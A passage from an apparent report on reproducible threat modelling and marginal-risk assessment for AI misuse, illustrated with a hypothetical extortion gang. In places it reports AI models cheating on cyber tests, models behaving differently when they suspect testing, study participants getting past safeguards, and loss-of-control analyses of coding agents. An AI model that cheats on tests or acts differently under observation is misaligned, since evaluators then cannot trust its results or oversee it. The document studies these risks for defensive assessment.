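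### Starting from what an attacker could reach

Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, all at Intel, object in *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) that an analyst using ATLAS has to re-examine the product for every attack. They propose going through the product's weaknesses once and recording which assets each one exposes and what an attacker could do to those assets. The analyst can then look up which attacks those capabilities make possible and reuse the analysis when a new attack appears.

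Pairing eight types of asset with nine capabilities an attacker can have over them gives a grid of 72 cells. The assets are inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the settings used in design and training, the criteria for checking a model, and the results of those checks. The capabilities are four ways of reading or observing an asset, four ways of changing it, and withholding it from others.

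The finer distinctions can reveal attacks that an analyst might miss by considering only whether the attacker could read or rewrite the dataset. Suppose a dataset has two sources. An attacker can make limited changes to one, subject to manual inspection, and can't read the other. The attacker can therefore "contribute" to the dataset as a whole, meaning add material without seeing the rest, and that is enough to poison it.

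The grid still needs clear labels. The paper gives the same five examples for checking criteria as for inputs, apparently through a copying error, so a team relying on them could enter one threat in two rows.

The list fits the extortion case poorly because all eight assets belong to the AI system. The gang can write any input it likes and read the output, but so can every other customer. The list leaves out the bookkeeper's money. A team could add it as a ninth type of asset, but the method has no steps for tracing how a model's output leads to a payment.

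### Working backwards from the harm

In an attack tree, the analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath. An "and" joins steps that are all required, and an "or" joins alternatives. The analyst divides each branch until the steps at the end are simple enough to assess. A fault tree has the same form, with an accident at the top and the failures that could cause it below.

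This method works well for extortion because the goal is obvious. "The firm pays" goes at the top, the four steps go beneath it, joined by "and", and the different ways of carrying out each step go beneath that step, joined by "or". The method works even if the victim doesn't own the system and the model hasn't malfunctioned.

A tree covers only the outcome at the top, so it can't reveal a harm that nobody has thought of. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) had a different reason for deciding against fault trees in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which studies how an AI company could lose control of agents that write its own code. Fault trees trace harm to the failure of individual parts, but a company could lose control gradually, through interactions between parts that all work. This is a good reason not to rely on trees for an AI system's uninstructed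 behaviour, but it matters less when a gang is planning the harm.

### Control loops

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering, used in aviation and other hazardous industries, that looks for such interactions. Mylius applied it to an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, where the concern was that the agent might leak the company's code. The method has four stages:

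1. List the losses that matter and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. Consider four ways in which each instruction could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.
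4. Work out why each of these could happen.

In the extortion case, one such instruction is the company's order to close an account. The company might never give the order. It might close an innocent customer's account, which could harm a customer whose business depended on it. It might close the gang's account after the emails had gone out, or suspend it for a day and then let the gang back in. A second team that knew the instruction would have the same four prompts.

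Because stage three doesn't require anything to be broken, STPA can find problems that a list of faults would miss. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a loss can occur even when every component in the loop works properly. In one of Mylius's scenarios, a security team notices a leak but delays the shutdown because of commercial pressure. Carlucci and colleagues found a similar weakness in timing, since an order to stop an agent is useless if the evidence waits in a queue until the damage is done.

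STPA covers the victims only if their losses are listed in stage one. Mylius's six losses all fall on the AI company, although Mylius notes that a full analysis may include other people's. Carlucci and colleagues also considered only losses from the developer's point of view. A team that copied either list would leave out the money stolen from small firms. The team could easily add this loss, but STPA would still cover little of how the gang chooses a firm or launders a payment, because the AI company doesn't control either.

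| Method | Starts from | Produces | Typical blind spot | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE and STRIDE-AI | A system diagram and six categories | Threats at each point in the diagram | Harm from a system that works as intended | Threats to an AI system |
| ATLAS | A catalogue of techniques | The techniques that apply, under shared names | New techniques and accidents | Known attacks on an AI system |
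| Asset-centric method | The system's weaknesses, eight asset types and nine capabilities | The attacks that the weaknesses allow | Victims outside the system | Threats to an AI system, including bought-in parts |
| Attack and fault trees | One harmful outcome | Combinations of steps that lead to it | Outcomes nobody thought of; gradual interactions | Deliberate misuse with a clear goal |
| STPA | Losses and a map of who controls what | Unsafe instructions and their causes | Steps outside the organisation's control | Uninstructed behaviour and failures of oversight |

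An attack tree is a reasonable choice for the extortion profile, with the four steps fixed in advance and F3's names used for the branches wherever they fit. The analyst can then use STPA to find ways the company's own controls might fail to stop the gang.

### How finely to divide the routes

Suppose Team A lists emails from a fake supplier, a fake lawyer and a fake tax office as three threats, and Team B lists "emails that impersonate someone the victim trusts" as one. Both teams have found the same thing, but counting the entries would make Team A look three times as thorough.

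The count can change even more when a team counts combinations of steps. If the gang has three ways of choosing targets, two of writing the message, three of gaining access and three of obtaining payment, a team could reasonably report either the attack tree's 11 endings or its 54 complete routes (3 × 2 × 3 × 3).

F3 records one technique with several sub-techniques when criminals do essentially the same thing in different ways. Under this rule, both teams would record one technique, impersonation, and Team A's three versions would be sub-techniques. The procedure then needs a rule for whether to count only techniques or sub-techniques as well. The October 2026 edition of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue, lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for conventional attacks on organisations' computer networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), so the total could be 227 or 706.

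A count can also change when attackers have done nothing new. In April 2026, MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "defense evasion" into "stealth" and "defense impairment" (*Updates*, 2026). A company that reported how many tactics it faced could have seen the number rise by one because of this split alone.

STPA has the same difficulty. Mylius used it to analyse an AI agent working inside an AI company, as did Carlucci and colleagues. Both analyses began with six losses, but Mylius worked from 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues from eight. The analyses had different scopes, so this isn't a fair test of agreement. But Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts using the same sources would plausibly arrive at different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but don't remove them.

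### When to stop

AI 800-1 lets developers decide when their threat profiles have adequate coverage. A reproducible procedure needs a rule for making that decision that a second team could apply.

One option is to stop listing routes when every cell of a grid contains either a route or a reason why there isn't one. For the extortion case, the rows could be the four steps and the columns the model's abilities to write text, search the web and send email, which gives 12 cells. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether the grid is full, which makes this the most reproducible rule. But the list may still be incomplete, because a cell could have a second route that nobody listed or the grid could be missing a row.

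The team can also work in rounds and stop when a round produces nothing new. This allows for threats that fit no cell, but the result depends on luck and effort. Suppose five threats remain, and each has a 10 per cent chance of coming up in any round. The team has a 59 per cent chance of a blank round (0.9⁵) and would then stop with all five missing. If the rule requires two blank rounds in a row, there is still a 35 per cent chance that the next two are both blank. The procedure should at least specify how long a round lasts and who takes part.

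Outside reviewers may think of threats that nobody on the team would, but they are also likely to be influenced by the team's list if they see it first. Carlucci and colleagues describe this problem in code review, where a reviewer who reads an AI agent's explanation tends to confirm it instead of judging the code independently. Reviewers should therefore write their own lists before they see the team's. This takes more work, but it produces two independent lists, and the team can use the overlap between them to estimate how many threats are missing from both.

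### Estimating what both teams missed

Ecologists use a method called capture-recapture to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later catch some more. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish in the lake.

The same reasoning works for threats. Suppose Team A finds 30 and Team B, working separately, finds 24, of which 18 are also on Team A's list. Team A therefore found 18 of Team B's 24 threats, or 75 per cent. If it found the same share of all threats, its 30 are 75 per cent of the total, which must be about 40:

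30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Between them, the teams have found 36 different threats (30 + 24 − 18), so an estimated four are missing. This estimate is only approximate because the numbers are so small. A standard formula for the margin of error gives an upper limit of about 45 threats in total, so anywhere from none to about nine could be missing.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that no threat is harder to find than another. Neither assumption is likely to be true, and the estimate is usually too low as a result. Suppose the teams' method could reveal 40 threats. Team A finds each with a probability of 75 per cent and Team B with 60 per cent, so on average they find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. Now suppose there are 20 more threats that neither team could find because both used STRIDE and the threats fit none of its categories. The true total is 60, but the teams' results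 are the same, so the estimate is still 40.

Shared sources have a similar effect. If both teams had read the same report on email fraud, they might have had 22 threats in common instead of 18. The estimate would then be about 33 threats, against 32 found, and the list would look almost complete. Overlap from reading the same report is not evidence of completeness, but the formula counts it as such.

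Language models could make separate teams more likely to overlook the same routes to harm. Mylius suggests that models could do more of the work in a structured analysis. Carlucci and colleagues used one model to propose scenarios and another to group them, but warned that this can skew which scenarios get considered. Two teams that asked the same model for ideas would have much the same blind spots, even if they never spoke to each other.

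The estimate can also be too high. If the teams described the same threats at different levels of detail, and the person comparing the lists recognised only 12 of the 18 matches, the formula would give 60. It would also be too high if one team focused on gaining access and the other on obtaining payment. A capture-recapture estimate is therefore worth calculating only after the teams have agreed on how to count threats.

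If the teams used different methods, such as a catalogue for one and STPA for the other, they would be less likely to miss the same routes. Their separate lists would be less alike, but that does no harm if the teams merge and freeze them before the rating. A later pair of teams could then repeat the whole exercise to test whether it produces a similar merged list.

### What NIST's proof means for a threat list

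In June 2026, NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had proved mathematically that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every adversarial prompt. The result might seem to imply that no finite list of threats can be complete either.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts an argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev's proof starts with an ideal system that accepts prompts of any length. Infinitely many prompts then break the company's policy, because anyone can keep lengthening a forbidden prompt by putting harmless sentences in front of it. Vassilev treats a guardrail as a program that accepts a statement about a prompt only if it can verify a proof of that statement.

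Vassilev uses the statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n", where n is some large number. It must be true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, because there are only finitely many programs of length n or less. Suppose the checker could verify it for one of them. A simple program could then search through every prompt and every proof until it found a prompt with a proof the checker accepts, and print that prompt. For a large enough n, this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So no checker can verify every true statement about forbidden prompts.

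Vassilev concludes that some forbidden prompts will get past any guardrail. This step is weaker than the rest, because the statement in the proof concerns how short a program could print the prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A filter that refused every prompt would let nothing harmful through, but it would also refuse every harmless prompt. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) includes this trade-off in its own result. It proves that a guardrail deciding which programs an AI agent may run cannot block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones, and that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

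Real systems limit the length of a prompt. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for these systems, and points out that there aren't enough resources on Earth to test every prompt within that limit.

These theorems don't show that a threat list must be incomplete, because they concern individual prompts and programs, whereas an entry in a threat list is a category. "The gang gets the model to write a threat despite its filter" is one entry, and it covers every wording that would work, including those nobody has thought of. A finite number of categories can cover an infinite number of cases, just as "odd" and "even" cover all whole numbers. A team could make its list complete by adding a category called "anything else", but testers couldn't use that entry to decide what to test.

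Vassilev's proof means that a team should list the route through a bypassed filter even if the filter stopped every prompt in a test, since a test covers only a sample of possible prompts. The team can still rate the route as unlikely, because the proof doesn't provide a method for finding the prompts that work. NIST describes the practical aim as making that search require more resources than attackers have.

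NIST recommends constantly searching for new attacks, regularly updating the guardrails, and preparing to recover quickly when one fails. Threat lists need updating too, so the procedure should date each list and name the events that require a review of it, such as a new edition of the catalogue, a change in the model's tools or permissions, or an incident that fits none of the entries.

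## Measuring what the AI system contributes to each route

Once the list of routes is final, the teams have to estimate how much the model helps the gang along each one. To do this, they need to compare what the gang could do with and without the model. They learn little from just seeing the model write threatening letters, look up bookkeepers or hide stolen money, because gangs did these things long before chatbots existed.

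### Choosing the baseline

Marginal risk is the difference between a result and a baseline, and assessors can easily leave the baseline unstated. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft doesn't specify which of the criminals' existing tools should serve as the baseline. Suppose 2 per cent of firms pay when the gang uses a search engine, 5 per cent when it uses last year's model, and 6 per cent when it uses the new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the search engine, but one compared with last year's model.

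The smaller figure measures the effect of releasing the new model, and the larger one measures the total effect of language models so far. If a company reported only the smaller figure, it could release ten models that each added one point and never report a marginal risk above one point, even though the share of firms that pay had risen by ten points. The teams should therefore use both no language model and the best alternative available on a stated date as baselines.

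The date matters because the alternatives improve quickly. The UK's AISI found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, did about as well on a set of narrow cyber tasks as the best models released four months before it. In the institute's 2025 tests, downloadable models lagged the best models by six to ten months. A marginal risk measured against downloadable models could therefore shrink within months, even though the gang would be just as dangerous as before.

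A baseline also has to cover quantity. Suppose each email has a 1 per cent chance of success whether or not the model writes it, but the gang can write 20 tailored emails a day by hand and 400 with the model. A test of the emails' quality would find no marginal risk, yet the expected number of victims would rise from one every five days to four a day.

### Three stages of evidence

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence about misuse into three stages. Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful thing at all, performance is how well it does it, and observed use is whether people actually use it that way.

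| Stage | Methods | What they can establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Red-teaming by people or by other models | The system managed the task, or something close to it, at least once | Whether a failure reflects the model or the tester; whether the help is worth having |
| Performance | Fixed question sets, experiments, cost comparisons | How often the system succeeds, at what cost, and how far it beats the baseline | Whether the result holds for real criminals |
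| Observed use | Company monitoring, investigations, incident databases | Somebody misused the system, and for what | How many cases nobody detected; what the next model will change |

A 2023 exercise shows why the first stage isn't enough. Students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, which drew policymakers' attention. But as Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise didn't test whether the students could have done as well with Google, and later studies that made such comparisons had less clear-cut results.

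A field experiment by Kreps and Kriner, which Goldstein and Sastry also describe, is a useful model for a performance test of emails that work by persuasion. Kreps and Kriner sent letters, some written by people and some by a language model, to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators answered the machine-written letters only a few per cent less often. Sending real threats to bookkeepers would be unethical, but a company that already trains its staff with fake phishing emails could include some written by a model.

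Goldstein and Sastry leave the threshold for "plausible" to judgement. To reach the same result, two teams would need a shared rule, such as one usable email in 100 attempts by testers with a stated level of skill.

### Automated tests and red teams

In an automated test, a program gives the model a fixed set of tasks and scores the results. Such tests are cheap, and a second team can repeat them if the first has recorded the conditions. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a test of hacking ability, gives each agent the same attack tools, two hours, and a limit of 150 or 500 steps depending on the type of task. It reports success over three attempts.

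The tasks are usually simpler than real crimes. AISI notes that its practice networks are easier targets than real ones because they lack some security features. A model may also have seen the answers during training, or it may cheat. AISI found cheating in 14.1 per cent of GPT-5.4's runs on cyber tests (67 of 475) and 7.8 per cent of Claude Mythos Preview's runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

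The teams need a rule for runs in which the model cheats. If a model succeeds in 40 of 100 runs but cheats in ten of those 40, its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as success, 30 per cent if it counts as failure, and 33 per cent if the testers discard the ten runs.

Expert red-teamers can change tactics when one fails, which a fixed set of questions can't do. But their results are harder to reproduce because they depend heavily on who does the testing. Goldstein and Sastry warn that employees may share their colleagues' blind spots or feel pressure to play down a risk, while outsiders may have to sign agreements that limit what they can publish.

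A red team's failure is also hard to interpret, because a better prompt might have worked. Researchers once improved a model's performance by adding "Take a deep breath" to the request. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang).

The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends giving the red team a task at least as easy as the real crime, and making up for any lack of time or skill by giving the team extra access or splitting the task into parts. If a capable team still fails, the model probably can't carry out the real crime either, at least for now. The institute also treats failure at one step as strong evidence that a model can't complete the whole chain. For a threat profile, however, that failure doesn't rule out the model helping with other steps. A model that can't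 launder money can't carry out an extortion scheme alone, but it can still write the emails for a gang that launders its own money.

### A trial with novices

The most direct way to measure marginal risk is an uplift trial, which compares people who have the AI system with people who don't. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran one on biology problems relevant to biosecurity. All of the work took place on computers.

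The participants had little or no experience with complex biological experiments. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without language models. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding and planning tasks. Each of them usually did one task, either with models or without.

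The comparison group could use ordinary web searches and other sources but no AI, not even the summaries that search engines show above their results. The other participants could also use several AI models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The eight sets of tasks covered general biology, laboratory troubleshooting and programming, with time limits from an hour and a half for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task.

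Access to the models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, about three and a half times the baseline. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy of 5 per cent means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or accuracy of 18 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, which corresponds to accuracy of 12 to 27 per cent if the baseline is 5 per cent.

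The novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. On the other, a long planning task, they scored 53 per cent and the comparison group scored 58 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone doing that task had received the key research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this left less for the models to add. If so, how much a model adds depends heavily on the baseline, and it adds most when people would otherwise have to search without knowing what to look for.

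Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert results, but the comparison favoured the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. However, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a more skilful user might have gained more. Nearly 90 per cent of participants with models reported no difficulty getting past the safeguards.

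The trial had other weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, and some had already worked on evaluating language models, unlike most novices. A few found test questions online. Claude Opus 4 became available only halfway through the trial, although few participants used it. Most questions had just two people attempting them.

### The same question in a laboratory

A second trial gave a very different result. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet alone or with language models while working in a real laboratory for eight weeks. The main outcome was completing a sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

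This trial was stricter in some respects, because Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance and the assessors didn't know who had used a model. But so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. Participants with models did get further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

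The two trials used many of the same models, so their results probably differ because the tasks did. A model can explain a laboratory procedure but can't physically carry it out, and both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If Team A cited the first trial and Team B the second, Team A could rate a model's contribution as large while Team B rated the same model's contribution as negligible. They could avoid this by rating each step of a route separately, using the first trial only for planning and the second only for hands-on work. Neither trial provides much evidence about fraud.

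### Matching the test to the attacker

For the extortion profile, the teams would need a trial whose participants resemble the gang. Their description of the gang already specifies five people with some knowledge of fraud, the skill to automate a chatbot, $100,000 and a week to work. It should settle the design:

- Participants: groups of five who know roughly how small firms approve payments and have some practice in automating a model. Security professionals would be too skilled.
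- Tools: the product as customers get it, including any web search or email, and whatever scripts the group can write. The comparison group gets everything except the model.
- Time: one week.
- Spending: at most $100,000, with a stated share for computing.
- Attempts: as many firms as the gang could approach in a week on that budget. One email from each participant would not be enough.

Few companies would pay for all of this. If a company tests for a day instead of a week, the procedure needs to specify how to adjust for the difference, or each team will choose its own adjustment.

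### How computing budgets change the result

Most tests of AI agents stop the model after a fixed number of tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million let the models solve a further 8 per cent or so of the tasks. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same amount to the success rate.

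A criminal could easily afford these budgets. An average run at the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and every run cost less than $60. The gang could pay for about 1,000 average runs with a tenth of its $100,000. But AISI's comparison of downloadable and closed models allowed only five attempts at each task, of 2.5 million tokens each.

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July, expresses the effect of a larger token budget as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon on narrow cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. Two teams could therefore test the same model correctly with different budgets and report results that differ sevenfold. A small budget also cuts off the longest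 tasks first. In one practice attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model could finish with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows success at each budget. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the final score is only a lower bound. A flat curve can also mislead, because the apparent plateau may come from a cap on the number of turns or a time limit, as *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out.

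Extra computing doesn't help with every task. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual computing budget. According to AISI, the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. An agent working for the extortion gang can check whether an email address exists but not whether a letter will frighten its reader, so extra computing would probably help it more with choosing targets than with writing letters.

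### What a second team needs to rerun a test

The U.S. AI Safety Institute asks developers to keep the results and a representative part of the test data, in addition to the tasks, prompts and settings. Part of the data is enough to show what a test is like but not to rerun it. The institute also asks developers to record how they prepared the data and which model, if any, graded the answers. AISI adds the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, which evaluators don't consistently report. NIST's draft on benchmarks, AI 800-2, adds the purpose of the test.

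Combining these with the problems described above gives a fuller list:

- the purpose of the test and the step of the route it bears on;
- the model version, the dates, and which safeguards were on;
- every task, with any known overlap with the model's training data;
- the prompts, settings, tools and surrounding software;
- the limits on tokens, turns, time and money, and the number of attempts;
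- the scoring rule, including the version of any grading model and the treatment of refusals and cheating;
- for tests with people, their backgrounds and training, how the testers assigned them to groups, and what the comparison group could use;
- the complete transcripts.

Even with all this, the second team won't get exactly the same number. Suppose Team A runs ten tasks 50 times each, and the model always solves five of them and never the other five. If Team A treats the 500 runs as independent, it will report a success rate of 50 per cent with a margin of error of about 4 points. But it has tested only ten tasks, and if Team B wrote ten new ones of the same kind, it could easily get 30 or 70 per cent. To avoid this mistake, AISI repeatedly draws new samples from its data, varying both the tasks and the runs, and reports how much the result changes.

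A company may also withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the test. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and two of the companies released new models during the trial. Once a model is withdrawn, a second team can regrade the existing transcripts but can't produce new ones from that model. The first team can limit this problem by running the old model and its replacement on the same tasks while both are available.

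Recent models often suspect that someone is testing them, so they may behave differently in a test than they do with customers.

### Evidence from actual misuse

Observing how attackers use a system can correct mistaken expectations about them. Goldstein and Sastry recall that in the 1980s US analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to hide from the police. A company that expects extortionists to use its model for writing emails might find that they mostly use it to research targets.

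Companies learn of misuse mainly by monitoring their own products. They can see what a customer asked for but rarely what happened next, and a request for an email demanding payment could come from an extortionist or an angry supplier. They can't monitor models that people have downloaded. Their counts also depend on how much of the misuse they detect. If 500 gangs use a model and the company catches 10 per cent of them, it reports 50. If it improves its detection to 20 per cent, it reports 100 the next year, even though the gangs' use of the model hasn't changed.

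Incident databases draw on more sources, but they also miss cases that stay hidden. Goldstein and Sastry warn that hidden cases may differ systematically from known ones. If so, adding more known cases won't remove the bias. For instance, if firms that paid a gang stay quiet, a database will make the gang look less successful than it is.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had told the agency that attackers were using AI agents with software originally meant for testing defences. The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker lacked. AI had changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks. An assessment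 team that looked only for new abilities would therefore have found no marginal risk.

The announcement is good evidence that attackers use AI in this way, but weaker evidence of how often they do. It depends on victims noticing an attack, recognising the part that AI played and reporting it, and all three could become more common as AI attacks get more publicity. "A marked rise" also isn't a number that two teams could enter in a profile. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) covers the same announcement, so a team that treated the two articles as separate confirmations would count it twice.

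The NCSC's annual figures are more exact, but they cover attacks of every kind, with or without AI, and stop just before the rise began. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the agency received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in the year to August 31, 2026. Of these, 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Two teams that used different counts from the same report could differ by a factor of 23.

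Even a complete count of misuse would not give the marginal risk. If 40 gangs used the model for extortion this year and 35 of them would have sent threatening emails anyway, the model added five gangs and any extra emails it led the other 35 to send. Investigators who seize records from one of those 35 could estimate the model's effect on that gang by comparing how many emails it sent, and how many firms paid, before and after it started using the model.

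## Rating likelihood and severity

Once the teams have estimated how much the model helps at each step, they need a rule for turning those estimates into a rating. They can look the rating up in a matrix, calculate it from probabilities, or let a program derive it from fixed rules. Each method depends on judgement at a different point, and the teams have to settle those judgements in advance for the procedure to be reproducible.

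### Scales and matrices

NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessments, SP 800-30, offers example five-level scales for likelihood and impact. On the likelihood scale, "very high" means an attacker is almost certain to start an event, "moderate" means somewhat likely, and "very low" means highly unlikely. Both scales use the same number ranges: 96–100 for very high, 80–95 for high, 21–79 for moderate, 5–20 for low and 0–4 for very low. The impact descriptions range from negligible harm to multiple catastrophic effects.

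The assessor rates how likely an event is to start and how likely it is to do damage once started, then looks up the overall likelihood in a table. In the extortion case, the gang is almost certain to send its emails ("very high"), but any one email is unlikely to work ("low"). In NIST's example table, these ratings give an overall likelihood of "moderate". A second table combines the overall likelihood with the impact to give the risk.

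The teams can't safely multiply the bands as if they were percentages. If an attempt is 96–100 per cent certain and has a 5–20 per cent chance of doing damage, multiplying gives an overall chance of about 5–20 per cent, which is in the "low" band. If Team A used the table and Team B multiplied, they would record different likelihoods from the same inputs.

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, raised more basic objections. One is that a matrix can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose a company does define NIST's likelihood bands as percentages, and defines a moderate impact as $100,000 to $1 million and a high impact as $1 million to $10 million. It faces two threats:

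- Theft of its customer database has a 20 per cent chance of costing $9 million. Low likelihood and high impact give a low risk in NIST's table.
- Extortion has a 21 per cent chance of costing $110,000. Moderate likelihood and moderate impact give a moderate risk.

The company would deal with the extortion first, although the expected loss from the theft ($1.8 million) is 78 times that from the extortion ($23,100).

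Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than chance when likelier risks tend to be less severe. Take a matrix that measures likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and calls anything above 0.5 high. A risk with one high value rates as medium, and a risk with none rates as low. Suppose the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with 0.375 on both scales rates as low, and its likelihood times its severity is 0.14. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 rates as medium, but its product is only 0.09. In this case every low-rated risk is larger than every medium-rated one, so a manager would do better to choose between them at random. Threats from AI could easily follow a similar pattern, since everyday fraud is common and does fairly little harm, while a biological attack would be rare and extremely harmful.

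Cox also argues that nobody can assign a severity level objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose a successful fraud costs $10,000 nine times out of ten and $5 million the tenth time. On the company's scale, a team would rate the severity low if it recorded the typical loss, moderate if it recorded the average ($509,000), and high if it recorded the worst case.

Matrices are quick to use, and broad levels help teams give matching ratings, but those ratings can hide a large disagreement. If Team A thinks a fraud has a 30 per cent chance and Team B thinks 70 per cent, both write "moderate". Two teams at 20 and 21 per cent would write different levels, even though their estimates are almost the same.

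### The extortion case in numbers

The teams could instead estimate how often the extortion succeeds and multiply that by the cost of each success. Suppose gangs run 1,000 campaigns a year, each against one small firm, and every success costs the firm $100,000. To succeed, a campaign must complete the four steps the teams fixed earlier. Each probability in this invented example assumes that the previous steps have worked.

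| | Without the model | With the model, Team A | With the model, Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a suitable target | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Write a convincing message | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Gain access to someone who can release money | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obtain payment | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Successes a year | 30 | 63 | 45 |
| Loss a year | $3 million | $6.3 million | $4.5 million |
| Loss the model adds | | $3.3 million | $1.5 million |

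Without the model, 3 per cent of campaigns succeed (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3). Team A estimates that the model raises this to 6.3 per cent, and Team B estimates 4.5 per cent.

The teams differ by only 0.1 on each of two steps, but Team A's added loss is 2.2 times Team B's. Their totals, $6.3 million and $4.5 million, differ by a factor of only 1.4. Subtracting the same $3 million from both totals leaves the $1.8 million gap unchanged but makes it larger relative to what remains, so marginal risk is harder to reproduce than total risk.

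A scale of levels might have hidden both the disagreement and the model's contribution. On SP 800-30's frequency scale for accidents, anything that happens 10 to 100 times a year counts as high. If the teams used that scale for the extortion, they would rate 30, 45 and 63 successes all as "high".

The calculation also assumes that gangs run 1,000 campaigns with or without the model. If the model let them run 2,000, Team A's probabilities would give 126 successes and an added loss of $9.6 million. This assumption affects the result more than the entire disagreement over the steps, and a team could easily make it without writing it down.

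### A six-step method

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out a fuller version of this calculation. It comes from SaferAI, the non-profit behind the scoring of company frameworks, and has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage from a success.
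3. Estimate these values for attackers who get no significant help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks whose scores give evidence of how much AI could change the values.
5. Ask experts what the values would be if attackers had an AI system that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of the yearly loss.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They used existing lists of attackers and targets where they could, which should help a second team reproduce the scenarios. But the lists suggested in the methodology allow 560 combinations. Assessors narrowed these down by asking which are common, realistic and likely to change with AI, so another group could reasonably choose a different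 nine.

The second step also leaves choices to the assessor. The cyber study divides an attack into tactics from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional attack techniques, and assumes that the attacker must succeed at every tactic included. Where the attacker has alternatives, the assessor decides whether it can try them all or must pick one. If the gang has two independent ways of reaching the bookkeeper, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, its overall chance is 51 per cent if it can try both (1 − 0.7²) and 30 per cent if it can try only one.

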